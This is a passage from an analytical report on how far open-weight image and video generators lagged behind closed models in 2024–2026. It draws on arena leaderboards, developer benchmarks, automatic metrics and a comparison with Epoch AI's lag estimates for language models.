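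The result was closer in image-to-video. The 24 August edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* lists Seedance 2.0 at 1191 points and H3 at 1184, with margins of 7 and 9 respectively. H3 had not yet matched Seedance 2.0 by the strict rule, but it was two points ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, which had been out for three months.

H3 also did well on Arena, though the evidence is weaker. An anonymous post, 0dev's *MiniMax-H3 Ties for Third in Text-to-Video Arena Benchmark*, gave its score as 1455, more than 283 points above the next open-weight model. A second 0dev post, *MiniMax-H3 Claims #1 Open Model Spot on Video Arena Leaderboard*, identified that model as HunyuanVideo 1.5. This is consistent with Arena's own numbers, since HunyuanVideo 1.5 had 1171 in March, 284 points below H3's reported score.

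H3 can also be compared with the closed models of 2025 through HunyuanVideo 1.5. In February, HunyuanVideo 1.5 was 21 points behind Seedance 1.0 Pro, 169 behind Veo 3 with sound and 197 behind Sora 2 Pro. H3's 283-point lead over HunyuanVideo 1.5 would have put it well ahead of all three. HunyuanVideo 1.5 was still the next-best open-weight model when H3 arrived, so probably no other open-weight model matched the three closed models on Arena sooner.

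The table below shows how suddenly the gap closed. Only the gaps are comparable from row to row, and those only roughly.

| Date | Ranking | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Rating gap | Voters choosing the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Dec 2024 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | Sora (1147) | HunyuanVideo (1071) | 76 | 61% |
| Feb 2026 | Arena, text-to-video | Veo 3.1 (1392) | Kandinsky 5.0 Pro (1178) | 214 | 77% |
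| Jun 2026 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | Seedance 2.0 (1211) | LTX-2.3 Fast (976) | 235 | 79% |
| 7 Aug 2026 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | Gemini Omni Flash (1245) | MiniMax H3 (1242) | 3 | 50% |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | Seedance 2.5 (1138) | MiniMax H3 (1140) | −2 | 50% |

The downloadable version of H3 lacks two components that MiniMax's own customers get. One produces 2K video. The other, H3-Context-IR, turns a prompt and any reference pictures or clips into a structured form for the model. Artificial Analysis now lists the model as "H3 (768p)", so the 2K component probably does not explain its scores. H3-Context-IR could have raised them if the voters saw clips from MiniMax's service. The downloadable version would then be somewhat worse than the ranking suggests, as may have happened with Tencent's HunyuanImage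 3.0.

### H3's rank since August

H3 kept its place through October, even though ByteDance, Google and Black Forest Labs had all released new models. In the 26 October edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks image-to-video models with sound, it was first with 1140 points. The top seven models were within 19 points, and each score had a margin of error of at least 15, so H3 was one of several joint leaders. It now scored higher than Seedance 2.0 (1121), this time with votes from screened evaluators only. Without sound, Gemini Omni Flash led H3 by 12 points, which means voters would prefer it about 52% of the time.

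Its position in text-to-video is less clear. Alibaba's Wan 3.0, from August, later took first place with 1242 points, according to the training company Build Fast with AI. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported that a ranking based on Artificial Analysis' scores still had one open-weight model in its top three in mid-November, but did not name the model.

Few other open-weight models are close to H3. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, from 25 November, H3 has 1159 points and Pika H3 Flex has 1124. Lightricks' LTX-2.5 Fast is third with 939, a gap at which voters would choose H3 over it 78% of the time. In its image-to-video list from 23 November, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 has 1133 points, Hyperflow H3 has 1120 and LTX-2.5 Fast has 912. Judging by their names, Pika H3 Flex and Hyperflow H3 are adaptations of MiniMax's model.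 If so, nearly all of the open-weight recovery in these two lists depends on one company's decision to publish its weights.

### MAGI-2

The main exception is Sand.ai, a Chinese start-up that released MAGI-2 Preview two days after MiniMax published H3's weights. In the 24 August ranking for image-to-video with sound, MAGI-2 Preview was sixth with 1100 points. It was 16 points above both HappyHorse-1.0, released in April, and Google's Veo 3.1, which Artificial Analysis lists as a January release. Even without H3, open-weight models would have matched HappyHorse-1.0 within four months and Veo 3.1 within seven.

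Sand.ai's page for *MAGI-2 Preview* links to the weights and gives the licence as Apache 2.0. Few people can run the model at home, however. It has 114 billion parameters, takes up about 307 gigabytes and needs eight NVIDIA Hopper data-centre chips, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026).

In November the full MAGI-2 led an image-to-video ranking, and Sand.ai promised to release its weights. The model was not on Artificial Analysis' open-weight list of 23 November, but neither was MAGI-2 Preview, so the list doesn't show whether Sand.ai has released the weights. Until the release is confirmed, MAGI-2 counts as closed.

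## Do other tests agree with the arenas, and why did the gap widen and narrow?

Independent tests mostly agree with the arenas that closed models were ahead, but developers' own tests tend to show open-weight models catching up earlier. The gap in image generation widened in 2025 because closed models improved faster. The gap in video has depended heavily on whether a few Chinese companies released the weights of their best models.

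### Developers' own tests

Stability AI tested an early version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) against Midjourney v5.1, then the newest Midjourney model (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). It took five prompts from each category of a public prompt collection and asked workers on an Amazon labelling service which model's images followed the prompt better. The workers chose SDXL in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons, equivalent to a lead of about 34 Elo points. But they judged only prompt-following, while arena voters may also reward beauty or realism. The arena tables have no score for v5.1, but they put SDXL 197 points behind Midjourney v6, which came out five months after SDXL.

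Tencent's test of its own video model covered more qualities. According to *HunyuanVideo* (2024), 60 professional evaluators judged clips made from 1,533 prompts, and Tencent ran its model only once per prompt so it couldn't pick the best result. HunyuanVideo scored 41.3% overall, against 27.4% for Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and 37.7% for the best of three Chinese models that Tencent did not name. It beat Gen-3 on motion and following the prompt, but Gen-3 was slightly ahead on visual quality.

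Artificial Analysis' arena also ranked HunyuanVideo above Gen-3 in December 2024. However, Tencent's claim that HunyuanVideo equals the leading closed models depends on not having tested Sora, which came out that month and led HunyuanVideo by 76 points in the arena.

Alibaba did include Sora in *Wan* (2025), where Wan 2.1 scored 0.724 and Sora 0.700 on Alibaba's own set of tests, Wan-Bench. Wan 2.1 was better at putting objects in the right place (0.590 against 0.458), but Sora was much better at imitating visual styles (0.606 against 0.328). Weighting the 14 tests differently could have put Sora ahead. The result still fits the lower end of the estimate that open-weight models took two to seven months to match Sora.

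### Automatic scores

Developers also cite VBench, a benchmark that automatically scores video on separate qualities such as smooth motion. *VBench* (2023) found that these scores closely matched human preferences for four early models. The benchmark has become less informative as models have improved, and its successor, *VBench-2.0* (2025), noted that scores for some qualities were approaching their ceiling.

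VBench scores can also disagree with viewers' preferences. In *SkyReels-V2* (2025), human raters preferred the open-weight SkyReels-V2 to Wan 2.1, but Wan 2.1 scored slightly higher on VBench for matching the prompt. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) reported that an open-weight model was 0.69% behind Sora on VBench, down from 4.52% for an earlier version, but this is therefore weak evidence that viewers would find the two models equal.

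Image benchmarks have the same problem. Podell and colleagues asked people to choose among images from two versions of SDXL and two older Stable Diffusion models. People chose SDXL 85% of the time, yet it had the worst result on FID, a standard automatic measure. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) compared six models' arena scores with their results on two popular benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. GPT Image 2 had the highest arena score but ranked in the middle on both benchmarks. The Boogu team, which develops an open-weight image model, attributed the mismatch to unrealistic prompts, scores near the maximum and test material that had leaked into training data.

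### Independent tests and a copy of Arena

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) collected 38,400 human ratings of how well images and clips matched 1,600 prompts from professional designers. The closed DALL-E 3 did best, averaging 4.3 out of 5 on simple prompts and 3.4 on prompts that involved skills such as counting or comparison. Open-weight models scored lower, which matches the arena results for SDXL, an open-weight model that trails DALL-E 3 by 99 points on Artificial Analysis. But the study did not include Playground v2.5, the open-weight model that tied with DALL-E 3 in February 2024, so it could not have shown that open-weight models had caught up.

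*K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows voters several outputs at once to make voting more efficient. A voter who ranks four images settles six pairwise comparisons. In simulations with 50 models, this method reached a stable ranking 16.3 times faster than Elo. K-Sort Arena also subtracts three times the uncertainty from each model's estimated ability, so a new model ranks below an equally good older one until it has enough votes. A lag calculated from such a ranking soon after an open-weight release could therefore be too long.

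The Boogu team built its own copy of LMArena, now called Arena, and collected over 4,000 blind votes on nine models. The scores had a correlation of 0.986 with LMArena's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the comparison covers at most nine models, and a few models of very different quality can easily produce a high correlation. Because the two arenas share a design, the agreement suggests that the votes are repeatable but doesn't show that they capture everything users care about.

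Boogu Arena ranked the Boogu team's model above ByteDance's closed Seedream 5.0 Lite. But the Boogu paper also reports results on Qwen-Image-Bench, where an AI model does the scoring, and there Seedream led the same Boogu version by 57.80 to 53.58 with English prompts.

The two large arenas disagree about how long open-weight models took to match GPT Image 1. On Arena, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 matched it after five months, while on Artificial Analysis the first open-weight match took fourteen. Results from Qwen-Image-Bench favour the longer lag, although they leave out two strong open-weight models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4.0. GPT Image 1 scores 54.24 on that benchmark, HunyuanImage 3.0 scores 51.35, and the best Boogu version, tested in June 2026, scores 53.73.

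### What a vote can miss

Votes on silent clips don't measure sound, where open-weight models were further behind. *T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 systems on 500 detailed prompts for video with sound. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the clips on how well they followed the prompt and how realistic they were.

| System | Weights | Follows prompt: video | Follows prompt: sound | Realism: video | Realism: sound | Average |
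|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Closed | 76.15 | 67.90 | 87.14 | 49.95 | 70.29 |
| Wan 2.6 | Closed | 78.52 | 74.95 | 82.05 | 35.18 | 67.68 |
| LTX-2 | Open | 63.97 | 64.74 | 89.95 | 36.23 | 63.72 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 + Hunyuan-Foley | Open | 66.23 | 40.09 | 86.75 | 41.65 | 58.68 |
| Ovi 1.1 | Open | 55.05 | 52.83 | 65.93 | 30.75 | 51.14 |

Ovi 1.1, which makes picture and sound together, was 19 points behind Veo 3.1. Adding sound to HunyuanVideo's clips with a second open-weight model left a smaller gap of 12 points. LTX-2, whose weights came out in January 2026, reduced it to 7. Its video was the most realistic of all 15 systems, but it was well behind Veo 3.1 in realistic sound and in following instructions for the picture. Sound also mattered in Arena's votes, where Veo 3's lead over the best open-weight model was about twice as large with it.

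The T2AV-Compass scores have their own weaknesses. Some of the researchers work for Kuaishou, which makes the closed Kling models, and the judge, Gemini, is a Google model that scored Google's Veo. Cao and colleagues also had people compare five of the systems, and the resulting ranking matched Gemini's, but LTX-2 was not among the five. Gemini agreed least with people on the realism of sound, where the gap between LTX-2 and Veo 3.1 was largest.

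Short clips also reveal little about how well models handle longer stories. Wan 2.6 failed on 22% of prompts with one event and 63% of prompts with four or more, while LTX-2 failed on 80% of prompts with four or more. Comparing short clips also gives no credit for length to models like SkyReels-V2, which its developers designed for films of unlimited length.

Arena votes also only partly measure how well a model writes text in images, because text affects a vote only if the prompt asks for it. The Boogu model came second on a test of Chinese text, behind the closed Seedream 4.5. But that test mostly checks whether the characters are correct in passages of under 100 characters. The Boogu team saw flaws when its faster version had to fill an image with text. Image editing needs a separate ranking, and open-weight models usually caught up sooner on it.

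Votes on default versions also leave out fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with the weights can do. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) described a version of SDXL tuned to produce images that people would prefer. In a test with 400 prompts, the tuned version beat ordinary SDXL 69% of the time and Midjourney 37% of the time. In Elo terms, tuning added about 139 points and left a gap of about 92. If the two results can be added together, ordinary SDXL was about 230 points behind, and tuning removed roughly 60% of that. The lag is therefore shorter for people who use well-tuned versions. But tuning doesn't always help. The two apparent adaptations of MiniMax's H3 on Artificial Analysis' November 2026 lists both score below H3.

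### Why the gap changed

The best-supported explanation for the wider gap in images is that OpenAI and Google began improving their models faster. Both companies already made image generators, but their 2025 models were much better than earlier ones. Open-weight models improved about as much in 2025 as in 2024, while closed models improved far more. GPT Image 1 accounted for half of the closed models' gain in 2025.

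Part of that jump may have come from better understanding of prompts, since OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, a general model that already handled text and pictures. GenAI-Bench had found in 2024 that models with stronger language components followed prompts better than SDXL. The Boogu team tested a related idea by having a language model rewrite prompts for its image model. This raised the base model's score on Qwen-Image-Bench from 51.00 to 53.73 with English prompts, closing about a fifth of the gap with GPT Image 2. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about their systems to show how much they gain this way.

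Training cost is a more speculative explanation for the gap in video. Open-Sora 2.0's developers trained a video model for $200,000, and the Boogu team put the theoretical cost of training its base image model at about $400,000. Many companies could afford that, but these figures don't show what it costs to match the best closed model, and such figures often leave out staff and failed experiments. Without comparable figures from Google or ByteDance, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to money.

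The evidence is stronger that companies widened the gap by keeping their best models closed. Black Forest Labs' closed FLUX models score 21 to 49 points above their downloadable [dev] versions. If Alibaba had released the weights of its closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, the gap between open and closed image models in September 2026 would have been 107 points instead of 160.

Alibaba's decisions mattered even more in video. It released the weights of Wan 2.2, but Cao and colleagues list Wan 2.5 and 2.6 as closed. If Alibaba had released Wan 2.6's weights too, open models would have trailed Veo 3.1 on their test by under 3 points instead of 7. Wan 3.0 was in use by October 2026, when researchers generated clips with it for *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026). It is probably closed too, because its earlier scores would have put it near the top of Artificial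 Analysis' November list of open-weight models, but it was not in the top three.

The reverse happened when MiniMax released H3 in August 2026 and the video gap almost disappeared. Companies' reasons for these choices are less clear. Tencent wrote that it released HunyuanVideo to narrow the gap and encourage experimentation, and Stability AI said it released SDXL to support research and transparency. One guess is that companies also release weights to attract users and developers, then keep later models closed once they can sell them. Alibaba's video models fit that pattern, but MiniMax released H3 when it was already close to the top.

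OpenAI has reportedly ended Sora, but that would not explain why the gap narrowed. Veo 3.1 had already overtaken Sora 2 Pro on Arena by February 2026, and H3 caught up with newer models from Google and ByteDance.

### Comparison with language models

Open-weight language models seem to have been closer to the leaders than open-weight image models were. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight language models had lagged by an average of about three and a half months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months. That increase is well within the first estimate's uncertainty, and Epoch AI had also changed its method.

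These figures are not directly comparable with the lags for images and video. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, most of which have right and wrong answers, while arenas measure taste. Epoch AI also counts a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as having matched GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. If open-weight models had to score higher, the lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four.

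For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI also worked backwards. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Roughly the same method can be applied to images. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight image model on Artificial Analysis' scale was FLUX.2 [dev]. It was ten points behind GPT Image 1, from April 2025, and clearly behind Seedream 4.0, from September 2025. The average lag over those five months was about six months if FLUX.2 [dev] and GPT Image 1 count as tied, and about eleven months if the open-weight model had to score at least as high as the closed one. By either rule, open-weight image models were further behind than open-weight language models.

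Chance affects both kinds of estimate. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a threshold often got a lucky score. If researchers test more closed models than open ones, closed models will seem to reach each level too early, and the lag will look longer. In the arena calculations, luck can make the lag look shorter instead, because the first of many open-weight models to reach a closed model's score counts as the match. Infinity 8B's early match with Recraft V3 may be an example.

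The lag for language models also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent estimates of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI has warned that its general estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models.
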